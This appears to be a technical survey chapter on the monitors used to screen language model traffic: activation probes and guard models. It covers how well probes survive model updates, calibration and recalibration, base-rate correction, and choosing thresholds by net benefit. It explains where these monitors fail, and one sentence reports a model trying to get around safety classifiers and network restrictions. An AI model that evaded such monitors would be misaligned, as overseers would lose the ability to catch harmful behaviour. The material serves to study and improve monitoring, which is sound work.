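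Token scores are more likely to reveal unknown errors when a builder runs the probe over a large amount of ordinary text and checks which tokens score highest. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this with a probe trained to distinguish text written by people from text written by ChatGPT. Across 2.8 million tokens of varied text, the probe responded most strongly to punctuation. In its training data, ChatGPT's texts ended in a full stop more often than the human texts, which more often ended in a space. The probe could therefore do well partly by using the last character, and a test set drawn from the same data would not have revealed this.

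### Giving the inputs names

Kantamneni and colleagues had first noticed the punctuation problem by another method, which tries to supply the names that activations lack. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list of features f, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. In its basic form, it calculates

f = ReLU(Ax + c)

x ≈ Bf + d

Training adjusts the tables A and B and the constants c and d so that the second line closely reproduces the activations with few features active. One of the autoencoders in the study has about 131,000 features, of which roughly 114 are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of living rooms. Researchers label a feature by showing a language model the texts that activate the feature most and asking for a description.

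A probe on a few labelled features would look much more like Rudin's five-item score. Kantamneni and colleagues built such probes for 113 classification tasks. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. With these readable inputs, the probes were somewhat less accurate on average than logistic regression on the raw activations. If a researcher chose the best method on validation data, having these probes as an extra option did not help either.

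The features did expose errors in two data sets. In the one with human and AI texts, a single feature that responded mainly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. In CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature often seemed right where it differed from the labels, so the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences. The majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them, which suggests that a probe could have scored well on CoLA while reproducing many wrong labels.

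This is the best evidence that readable features can reveal what accuracy figures do not. But the researchers found that they could have made both discoveries with ordinary logistic regression, once they knew to look at its highest-scoring tokens and the examples where its predictions differed from the labels. The autoencoder's practical advantage was that its features already had descriptions and could be examined separately.

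The descriptions can also be wrong. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". This is a version of the problem Rudin describes, since the label is an explanation that may not match what the feature detects. A correct label can be too broad. The living-room feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English texts but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

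### Attributions from polynomial probes

Oldfield and colleagues present their polynomial probes as more interpretable than neural networks, because each score splits into separate terms. Take the earlier example in which a text is harmful when exactly one of two activations is 1. The probe's score expands to

(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂

If both activations are 1, each adds one point on its own and the pair subtracts two, so the score is 0. A builder can see that the combination cancelled the two separate signals. With real activations, the degree-2 terms show how much each pair contributed. The builder can also compare the linear part of the score with the rest to see whether a text would have been flagged without any interactions.

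These attributions are exact, but they don't show what each pair of activations represents, so they are no easier to interpret than the weights of a linear probe. Someone would still have to find texts that activate the important pairs and work out what those texts have in common. Until then, the attributions can't show whether the probe relies on harm or on an accidental pattern in the training data. Contrast sets can show this without anyone interpreting the activations.

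### Reusing a probe when the model changes

Developers often replace and update their models, and would rather not train and check a new probe each time. Tsatsos tested whether they need to by taking probes trained on four base models and applying them unchanged to two successors of each model. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model, trained further on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

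Tsatsos defines a model's safety direction as the line from its average activations on harmless prompts to its average on harmful ones. This direction rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

A rotation of 35° sounds large, but geometry suggests it should do limited damage. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves with equal spread, then

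AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of that spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rotation by an angle θ reduces d to d × cos θ. For the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to d = 2.09. A 35° rotation reduces d to 1.71 and the AUROC to 0.886. The reused probe did slightly better, at 0.897, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect its score.

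Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and distillation rotated most of them about as much as it rotated the safety direction. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC, so developers should test a probe on the new model to find out whether it still works.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) gives more reason for caution. Duan trained linear probes for four tasks on two chat models and then updated the models in 12 ways. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, did little harm. At most 3.3% of probes in any quantization group lost 0.05 or more in AUROC. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of probes lost that much, and about one in seven ended up with an AUROC below 0.70.

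The choice of task probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Duan's probes were most stable when trained on XSTest, where only 8% had a large loss, compared with 36% of probes for harmful prompts from WildGuardMix and 57% of probes for personal information. Tsatsos trained only on XSTest, which may be an unusually favourable case. Tsatsos also chose layers that worked well on the base model, while Duan counted probes at six fixed depths.

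The updated models usually still contained the information that the damaged probes needed. When Duan trained new probes on a selection of these models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. An easier repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient criterion that required recovering only half of the lost AUROC. The probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original level.

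### Probes that work on unrelated models

Duan's repair requires a new map for every update. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by changing what the probe reads. They choose several hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by how closely it resembles every anchor:

rⱼ = arccos(g(x)·g(aⱼ) / (|g(x)| |g(aⱼ)|))

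Here g(x) joins the activations for text x from all the model's layers into one list, and aⱼ is the jth anchor. The formula gives the angle between the list for x and the list for aⱼ. Models of different sizes produce lists of different lengths, but each model gives one angle per anchor, so the same probe can run on all of them. A new model only has to process the anchors once, without labels.

In the safety tests, the probes predicted whether another language model, Llama Guard, would label a reply as unsafe. Moving a probe to a different model reduced its average AUROC from 0.949 to 0.864 on one set of prompts and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. These averages cover six models, and the best probe for each was selected using the other five. On model families outside that group, the AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.88, although the lowest results are imprecise because those models gave very few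 unsafe replies. Losses were also larger when measured as detection at a false positive rate of 10%.

The method works across much less closely related models than Tsatsos's probes did, which only had to work on direct descendants of the same model, but it loses more accuracy. It may also make probes somewhat easier to interpret, because each weight belongs to an anchor text that a person can look up. A builder could see that a flagged request was close to several anchors about weapons. A probe with 600 anchors would still fall far short of Rudin's standard, and two texts can be close for reasons unrelated to harm.

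### Why a reused probe may need a new threshold

A probe with a fixed threshold can start flagging more prompts even if its AUROC is stable, because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts can all rise together. In Tsatsos's tests, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the alarming but harmless prompts on the base models. On the distilled models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68%, although their AUROC had barely changed.

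Thresholds also failed to carry over from one data set to another on the same model. Tsatsos set each threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts, then applied it to OR-Bench. The thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts there, because the probes gave those prompts lower scores than they gave XSTest's harmful prompts. A developer who reuses a probe should therefore measure its error rates again whenever the model or the traffic changes.

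## Checking and correcting calibration

When Tsatsos reused probes on distilled models, the probes' scores rose but their ranking of prompts barely changed. A probe's probabilities can therefore become wrong with little change in its AUROC. Neither the theory of logistic regression nor the measurements on monitors gives much support to the common belief that linear probes are better calibrated than neural networks or language models.

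### Measures of calibration

Suppose a monitor gives each of 1,000 conversations one of five probabilities of harm, and people then label them all.

| Predicted probability | Conversations | Harmful | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 200 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 200 | 70 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 170 | 0.85 |

The simplest check compares the average prediction with the observed rate of harm. Both are 0.50 here, so the monitor passes, even though four of its five probabilities are off by 0.10. The check detects consistent overestimates of harm but misses errors that cancel out.

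A calibration curve plots the observed share against the predicted probability, and a perfectly calibrated monitor's curve is the diagonal. This monitor's curve is above the diagonal at low probabilities and below it at high ones, so the monitor is overconfident. The curve shows more than any single number but needs a lot of labelled data. If the true share is 0.15, chance moves the observed share by about 0.025 in either direction with 200 conversations and by about 0.08 with 20.

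The calibration intercept and slope summarise the curve. The builder turns each prediction back into a score, s = ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression with that score as its only input:

ln(odds of harm) = a + c·s

A well-calibrated monitor has an intercept a of 0 and a slope c of 1. A slope below 1 means its predictions are too extreme, and the slope in the example is about 0.58. Researchers usually estimate the intercept separately, with the slope fixed at 1, so that a negative value means the monitor overestimates harm overall. These two numbers don't always reveal a curve that bends, such as one that is too high in the middle and too low at both ends.

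The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |oₘ − pₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m, N is the total number of cases, oₘ is the observed share and pₘ is the average prediction. The ECE in the example is 0.08. The ECE doesn't show whether the monitor's predictions are too high or too low, and it depends on the choice of bins.

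A common variant of ECE hides even more miscalibration. It compares a monitor's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right, so a 0.1 probability of harm counts as 90% confidence that the text is harmless. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this variant. Suppose a monitor gives 100 conversations a 0.9 probability of harm, and 80 of them are harmful. It gives another 100 a probability of 0.1, and none are harmful. The monitor is 90% confident in every verdict and right in 180 of 200 cases, so its ECE is 0, even though it overestimates the rate of harm in each group by 0.1.

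The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for harmful cases and 0 for harmless ones). The monitor in the table scores 0.200, and perfect calibration would only improve this to 0.192. The remaining 0.192 reflects how well the monitor separates harmful from harmless conversations, so a poor Brier score doesn't show that a monitor is badly calibrated. The ECE doesn't measure this separation, so a useless monitor that gave every conversation 0.5 would have an ECE of 0 on this data.

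### Four levels of calibration

Ben Van Calster and colleagues, who study clinical prediction, arranged these checks into a hierarchy in 2016.

| Level | What must hold | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction equals the share of harmful cases | Compare the two numbers |
| Weak | Predictions are also neither too extreme nor too cautious overall | Intercept of 0 and slope of 1 |
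| Moderate | Among cases with a predicted probability p, a share p is harmful | Calibration curve |
| Strong | The same holds for every combination of inputs | Not feasible in practice |

"A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models Was Defined: From Utopia to Empirical Data" describes strong calibration, which requires accurate probabilities for every combination of inputs, as utopian and moderate calibration as a sensible goal. The difference can matter for monitors. Suppose a monitor gives 100 coding requests and 100 chemistry requests a probability of 0.2, and 5 of the coding requests and 35 of the chemistry requests are harmful. Since 40 of the 200 requests are harmful, the monitor is moderately calibrated at 0.2, but anyone relying on it to review chemistry requests would badly underestimate the risk. No builder can check every combination of thousands of activations, but plotting a separate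 calibration curve for each important topic would catch an error like this.

### Why logistic regression can be overconfident

Neural networks are often overconfident. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) cites an image classifier that was 87% confident on average but right only 72% of the time. The paper argues that a simple model with plenty of data can be overconfident too, although the usual explanation is that neural networks have enough parameters to memorise their training data.

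Logistic regression does have a guarantee, but only on its own training data. When training has found the best constant b and the best weights, without a penalty, the following sums over the training examples are zero:

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

Σ xᵢⱼ(pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0 for every activation j

Here yᵢ is 1 if example i is harmful and 0 if not. The first equation makes the average prediction equal the share of harmful examples. Multiplying the other equations by their weights and adding everything up gives Σ sᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0. This and the first equation are exactly the conditions for a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. An unpenalised logistic regression is therefore weakly calibrated on its training data, whether or not it has learnt anything useful. This no longer holds if the software penalises the constant or gives the two classes different weights.

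Bai and colleagues prove that unpenalised logistic regression is overconfident on new data even under ideal conditions. They assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution, that a logistic model generated the labels, and that there are many more examples than inputs. For any prediction above 0.5, the true probability is lower by an amount roughly proportional to d/n, the number of inputs divided by the number of examples, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves the gap. In a simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 inputs, the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

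The proof builds on work by Pragya Sur and Emmanuel Candès (2019), who worked out how the fitted weights behave when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of examples. For a prediction p with score s, the true probability is the average, over a standard normal variable Z, of

σ((L\*/L)·cos θ·s + L\*·sin θ·Z)

Here σ is the function that turns scores into probabilities, L\* is the length of the true list of weights, L is the length of the fitted one, and θ is the angle between them. Suppose the lengths are 2 and 2.4 and the angle is 20°. When the model predicts 0.9, the true probability is about 0.83. The overlong weights alone would lower it to 0.86, and the angle accounts for the rest of the error. Cases with the same prediction differ in ways that the fitted weights miss, and averaging over those differences pulls the true probability towards 0.5.

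The result concerns systematic error when the number of inputs grows along with the number of examples. If the number of inputs stays fixed as the data grow, classical theory predicts small errors that are about equally likely in either direction. A clinical model with five predictors and thousands of patients is close to the classical case, but a probe that takes thousands of activations as inputs is not.

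### When the penalty sets the confidence

A probe can often separate its training examples perfectly even when there are more examples than activations. Thomas Cover showed that a flat boundary can typically separate randomly labelled examples if there are fewer than about two examples per activation. Once the classes are separated, doubling all the weights keeps every training prediction correct and makes it more confident. Without a penalty on large weights, the weights would therefore grow without limit, and the predicted probabilities would approach 0 and 1.

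A tiny example shows what a penalty does. Take one harmful example at x = 1 and one harmless example at x = −1, with a single weight w. Training minimises

2·ln(1 + e^(−w)) + (λ/2)·w²

where λ is the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty λ | Fitted weight | Predicted probability for the harmful example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 2.13 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 5.83 | 0.997 |

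Every row has the same data, boundary and ranking. The probability differs only because the builder chose a different penalty, and the two examples provide no basis for preferring one row over another.

Monitor studies differ widely in how closely they match this situation. Tsatsos had about one training prompt for every nine activations. McKenzie and colleagues had around 8,000 synthetic examples and 8,192 activations, so their averaging probe could probably have separated its training data too. They stopped training early, which limits the weights much as a penalty does, so the probe's confidence depends partly on when they stopped. Oldfield and colleagues had about 13 examples per activation for Gemma 3 27B, which is closer to the conditions of Bai and colleagues' theorem.

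Bai and colleagues point out that a penalty on squared weights will generally improve calibration if it shortens the weight vector without turning it too far from the right direction. Builders usually choose the penalty that gives the best accuracy, which may not give the best calibration. For their linear probes, Oldfield and colleagues tried six penalties, the strongest 100,000 times the weakest, and kept whichever did best on validation data. Anyone who wants usable probabilities should also compare log loss or calibration curves across the penalties.

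### Calibration of probes

The direct evidence on simple and flexible monitors comes mainly from two appendices, and neither shows that linear probes are better calibrated.

McKenzie and colleagues plotted calibration curves for three kinds of probe, two that combine token scores with a fixed rule and one that uses attention. All three tended to underestimate the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels. Calibration was worst on the mental health posts, where the probes also ranked cases badly, and on a set of conversations between doctors and patients. The result on the doctor-patient conversations may be partly noise, since that test set had only 86 cases. Most of the fine-tuned and prompted language models were also poorly calibrated on the same test sets. The paper's text doesn't give ECEs, so it is hard to say whether the probes or the language models were better calibrated.

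The underestimates probably come from the difference between synthetic training examples and real conversations. Signs of high stakes may be weaker in a doctor's notes than in text written to illustrate them. A shortage of high-stakes training examples is a less likely cause, because GPT-4o wrote the examples in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and half of the test cases were high-stakes.

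Oldfield and colleagues computed the ECE of their polynomial probe and of a neural network probe that can also stop after any of its layers. They judged both reasonably well calibrated at every stopping point. Since the polynomial's first stopping point is the linear probe, this suggests that flexibility made little difference to calibration. But they trained and tested these probes on texts from the same collection, WildGuardMix, and calibration is easiest when training and test texts share a source.

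Their results on other collections differ. If a monitor is calibrated, at least half of the cases it gives a probability above 0.5 must be harmful. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts of which about 7% are toxic, only 33% of the linear probe's flags at that threshold were correct, compared with 39% for the neural network and 44% for the polynomial. All three therefore overestimated harm, and the linear probe was the furthest off.

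Some of this reflects a disagreement about what is harmful. For example, the probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, which is labeled harmless in ToxicChat. But much of it is due to the low base rate of toxic prompts. The linear probe flagged 79% of the toxic prompts and 12.5% of the others. At those rates, 86% of its flags would have been correct if half of the prompts had been toxic.

### Calibration of guard models

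Guard models are external classifiers made by fine-tuning a language model to judge prompts or replies. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on 12 public data sets. To get probabilities, they compared how likely each guard was to give each of its two possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", much as McKenzie and colleagues did with prompted classifiers.

Among the guards, WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for replies, at 11.4%. The researchers regard anything above 10% as poor. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Most guards also missed harmful texts more often than they flagged harmless ones, so they were overconfident mainly when they declared texts safe. Under jailbreak attacks, the ECE for prompts rose to between 35% and 69%.

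The averages for prompts are misleading because two of the seven data sets contain only harmful prompts. A monitor that is well calibrated on mixed traffic will give some harmful prompts a 0.7 probability of being harmful. On those two data sets, each of those predictions counts as a calibration error, so a low ECE there mostly reflects a tendency to label everything harmful. Excluding the two data sets changes the ranking.

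| Guard | Average ECE, seven data sets | Average ECE, five mixed data sets |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.1% |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 15.5% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-Guard | 28.5% | 19.7% |

On the mixed data sets, the guards are much closer together and WildGuard is no longer the best. All six are still poorly calibrated.

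Liu and colleagues also conclude that a guard's reliability depends on which language model wrote the reply. They base this on ten groups of 33 to 69 replies each, which is too few for a stable ECE. If 33 replies fall into five bins and the guard is about 80% confident, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated guard an ECE of around 12%. The permissive version of Aegis-Guard had an ECE of 12.1% on the full set of replies but at least 17.4% on each of the ten groups. Noise could produce that pattern, as could real errors in opposite directions that cancel out in the full set. Some differences between groups are too large to be noise alone, such as WildGuard's ECE of 9% on one model's replies and 37% on another's.

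Two further tests suggest why these probabilities are unreliable. The original Llama-Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe but gave the single word "unsafe" only 18.2%, even though that word alone is not a request. The researchers also replaced replies with a blank and had guards judge the blank reply. Llama-Guard 3 gave it an average probability of being safe of 63% after a harmless prompt and 16% after a harmful one, apparently because it was still judging the prompt instead of the reply.

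These results don't show that guards are worse calibrated than probes. Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, while most of the guards came from teams that used different training data and definitions of harm. A fair comparison would train both on the same examples, test them on the same new data and recalibrate them in the same way.

### Recalibrating a monitor

Recalibration adds a function that converts the monitor's scores into better-calibrated probabilities, without changing the monitor itself. The builder fits this function on labelled examples that were not used to train the monitor.

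Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

The builder chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled examples. A T above 1 moves all the probabilities towards 0.5. For the monitor in the first table, T would be about 1.7, which turns 0.95 into 0.85 and 0.75 into 0.66. Because T is the only number to learn, about 100 examples can be enough. But a prediction of 0.5 always stays at 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct a monitor that overestimates or underestimates harm throughout.

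Platt scaling adds a constant:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c·s + a)))

This is the same regression that defines the calibration intercept and slope, now used to correct the predictions. It can fix a general bias as well as overconfidence, and it preserves the ranking as long as c is positive. It needs somewhat more data, with a reasonable number of examples from both classes. If the scores separate the two classes perfectly, c would grow without limit. John Platt's original method prevents this by using targets slightly above 0 and slightly below 1. With 100 harmful examples, the target for each is 101/102, or 0.990.

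Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. It sorts the examples by score and averages neighbours whenever their labels are in the wrong order. Six examples with labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 get probabilities 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. This method can correct a curve of any rising shape, but it can produce extreme probabilities from very little data. Here, two harmful examples were enough to produce a probability of 1. A common rule of thumb is to use isotonic regression only with a thousand examples or more. It also creates ties, which can change the AUROC slightly.

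The source of the labelled examples can matter more than the method. Liu and colleagues first fitted one temperature per guard on the 450 prompts of XSTest and applied it elsewhere. On the four other mixed sets of prompts, this changed the average ECE by at most about 1.5 percentage points and made calibration worse for two of the six guards. They then fitted temperatures for three guards on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training set.

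| Guard | ECE on WildGuardMix prompts | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |

The 100 relevant examples helped much more than the 450 from elsewhere, but the guards were still poorly calibrated. These guards tend to classify texts as safe, so Platt scaling might have worked better, but the researchers did not test it.

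Contextual calibration, one of two tested methods that need no labels, has the guard model classify a blank text and treats the result as bias. It then divides the odds of harm for every real text by the odds for the blank. WildGuard gives a blank text a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm for every real text by 199, which raises a 2% probability of harm to 80%.

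Liu and colleagues recommend this method for prompts because it lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards. But without the two data sets that contain only harmful prompts, it lowered the average for only two guards, and WildGuard's rose from 18% to 34%. Much of the apparent benefit came from making the guards rate prompts as more likely to be harmful on data where every prompt was harmful.

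Batch calibration corrects the guard's scores using its average prediction over many unlabelled texts, instead of its prediction on a blank input. This in effect assumes that harmful and harmless texts are about equally common. On real traffic, where almost everything is harmless, it would give a text with an average score a 50% probability of harm.

### Correcting for the base rate

Even a monitor with excellent calibration on balanced test data will greatly overestimate harm in live traffic, because harmful cases are so much rarer there. If the builder knows both base rates, Bayes' rule gives a correction. The odds that a text with activations x is harmful are

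odds(harm given x) = [P(x given harmful) / P(x given harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the base rate. The first factor compares how common such a text is among harmful and among harmless texts. If that stays the same, moving from a training share π₀ to a live share π₁ changes only the second factor:

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Suppose half the training examples were harmful, but only 1 in 10,000 live cases is harmful. A prediction of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1, and the correction divides those odds by 9,999. The new odds are 99/9,999, so the new probability is 99/(99 + 9,999), or about 0.98%.

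| Probability on balanced data | Probability when 1 case in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

For a logistic regression, the correction only changes the constant b, here by subtracting about 9.2, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. A change in the base rate can also reverse the direction of an error. If 70% of the conversations that a probe scores at 0.5 on balanced data are high-stakes, the score is too low. In traffic where one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, only about 0.23% of the conversations with that score would be high-stakes, so the uncorrected 0.5 would be far too high.

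The table also shows why good results on balanced data offer limited reassurance. The difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 adds almost nothing to an ECE, but the correction turns these scores into 9% and 50%. The correction also does not remove overconfidence. If only 95% of the cases a monitor scores at 0.99 on balanced data are really harmful, the corrected probability should be 0.19%, about a fifth of the 0.98% in the table. A builder should therefore fix overconfidence before correcting for the base rate.

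The correction assumes that harmful and harmless texts in live traffic each resemble their training examples, and that only their proportions differ. Monitor builders often break this assumption on purpose by training on harmless texts that look dangerous. At its default threshold, Tsatsos's probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B flagged 67% of toxic prompts, 29% of alarming but harmless ones and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. If the harmless texts in live traffic are like the alarming prompts, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 2.3. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability that the flag is correct is then 0.02%. If they are like ordinary instructions, a flag multiplies the odds by at least 22, and the probability is at least 0.2%. Real traffic contains both kinds, in proportions that no formula can supply.

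Builders rarely know the live base rate either. In principle, they could infer it from the share of traffic the monitor flags. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 1.009% of traffic if 1 case in 10,000 were harmful, and 1.000% if none were. But if the true false positive rate were 1.01% rather than 1%, a difference that is almost impossible to rule out, the estimated base rate would more than double.

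Labelling live cases is more dependable, but a random sample would need about two million conversations to include 200 harmful ones. Sampling within ranges of the score requires far fewer labels. For example, reviewers could label 200 of the conversations that the monitor scored between 0.99 and 0.999. The share that is harmful estimates the true probability for that range, without any assumption about the base rate or the training data. This works well for high scores, where harmful cases are relatively common, but badly for low scores, which may include most of the traffic and only a few harmful cases.

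### When ranking is enough

A monitor that only has to flag cases doesn't need calibrated probabilities. If reviewers read the 500 highest-scoring conversations each day, any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores won't change which ones they read.

Calibration matters when someone uses the predicted probability itself. A company might add up a monitor's probabilities to estimate how many harmful requests it receives. If the predictions are too high by 0.001 on average, the company will estimate 1,100 harmful requests in a million that contain only 100. A developer who weighs the harm of missing an attack against the harm of refusing a harmless request also needs to know whether nine in ten requests scored 0.9 are harmful, or one in a thousand.

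Systems with several monitors can depend on calibration even if nobody reads the probabilities. One of McKenzie and colleagues' designs averages the scores of a probe and a language model, which assumes that the two are on comparable scales. If one monitor scores almost every text near 0 or 1 and the other stays close to 0.5, the first will decide most verdicts, even if it is less accurate. Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe stops computing once its probability is far enough from 0.5, so an overconfident early stage would make it stop too early on cases that later stages might have got right.

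## Setting thresholds and passing uncertain cases to a second model

A monitor's scores have no effect until its builder sets a threshold and decides what happens to the cases above it. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model detected 55%. Whether either would do more good than harm at that rate depends on how rare harmful cases are and how bad a false alarm is.

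### A million exchanges

Suppose a monitor screens a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Serious misbehaviour can be at least this rare. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, monitoring inside the company caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (100 in a million).

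| | Probe | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 43 | 55 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 57 | 45 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.43% | 0.55% |

If the two detection rates hold on this traffic, the language model catches 12 more harmful exchanges than the probe with the same number of false alarms. But a reviewer would need to review about 180 flagged exchanges to find one harmful one, compared with about 230 for the probe.

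### Net benefit

Medical researchers use a measure called net benefit to decide whether acting on a model's predictions is better than doing nothing. It starts from the probability p at which acting becomes worthwhile. Let B be the harm that a correct flag prevents and C the harm that a false alarm does. Flagging an exchange that has a probability p of being harmful brings an expected gain of p·B and an expected loss of (1 − p)·C. At the point where flagging is only just worthwhile, the two are equal:

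p·B = (1 − p)·C, so C/B = p/(1 − p)

If a monitor screens n exchanges and produces TP correct flags and FP false alarms, the total gain is TP·B − FP·C. Dividing by n and by B gives

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Net benefit is the number of harmful exchanges caught per exchange screened, minus a penalty for false alarms. At p = 1%, 99 false alarms cancel out one catch, and at p = 0.1%, 999 do. The table gives the total net benefit for all million exchanges.

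| Policy | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Probe | −58 | 33 |
| Language model | −46 | 45 |
| A monitor that catches all 100, with 1% false positives | −1 | 90 |
| Flag everything | −10,000 | −901 |

If a flag means refusing the request, p = 1% may be reasonable, since it means one missed case is as bad as 99 wrongful refusals. At that value, both monitors do worse than flagging nothing. If a flag only sends the exchange to a second model, a false alarm uses only a little computation, so p = 0.1% is plausible, and at that value both monitors help. The right value of p depends on how bad the builder thinks each mistake is, so no data can settle it.

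At p = 1%, even a monitor that caught every harmful exchange would do slightly more harm than good at this threshold, so a better model can't solve the problem. Raising the threshold can solve it by reducing false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and the monitor would only have to catch 11 of the 100 harmful exchanges to do more good than harm.

A monitor has a positive net benefit when the share of its flags that are correct exceeds p. That share is an average, and the flags just above the threshold are usually the least likely to be correct. A builder should therefore keep lowering the threshold only while the next exchange to be flagged has at least a probability p of being harmful. If the monitor's probabilities are calibrated for live traffic, the best threshold is p.

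For a monitor whose probabilities are calibrated on balanced data, a threshold of 1% on the corrected probability corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.91 when the base rate is 0.1%, and about 0.99 when it is 0.01%. At the 0.01% base rate, the common default of 0.5 on the uncorrected score would make sense only if one miss were as bad as 9,999 false alarms.

### Comparing monitors at low false positive rates

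Researchers often want to compare monitors before anyone has chosen p. The detection rate at a single low false positive rate is easy to understand, but Cunningham and colleagues (2025) considered it too noisy. With 1,000 harmless test cases, a false positive rate of 0.1% puts the threshold between the two highest scores, so one odd case can move the threshold a long way.

They instead used the area between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, which can be written as an average detection rate:

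log-scale AUROC = (1 / ln 100) × ∫ TPR(f) / f df, from f = 0.001 to f = 0.1

Here TPR(f) is the detection rate at a false positive rate of f. Two invented monitors, C and D, show how much the choice of scale can matter. The table gives the harmful exchanges each would catch in the example.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Caught by C | Caught by D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 30 | 5 |
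| 0.32% | 3,200 | 40 | 15 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 50 | 35 |
| 3.2% | 32,000 | 60 | 65 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 70 | 90 |

If we join these points with straight lines and extend them to the point where everything is flagged, C has an ordinary AUROC of 0.83 and D has 0.92. On the logarithmic scale, C has 0.50 and D has 0.41. C is the better monitor for refusing requests, since at p = 1% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, its net benefit is 20 and D's is −5. But D is the better first filter if 100,000 requests can get a second look.

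The range of false positive rates should depend on what happens after a flag. The range from 0.1% to 10% suits a first filter better than a monitor that refuses requests, because a production system may refuse far less than 0.1% of its traffic.

### What a set of error weights implies

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2.

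The weight of 50 may suggest that a false alarm is worse than a missed attack, but the weights apply to error rates, and harmless exchanges vastly outnumber attacks. If the base rate is π, the average cost per exchange is

(1 − π) × false positive rate × C + π × miss rate × B

Setting the ratio of the two weights equal to the ratio of these costs gives

p/(1 − p) = (weight for false alarms / weight for misses) × π/(1 − π)

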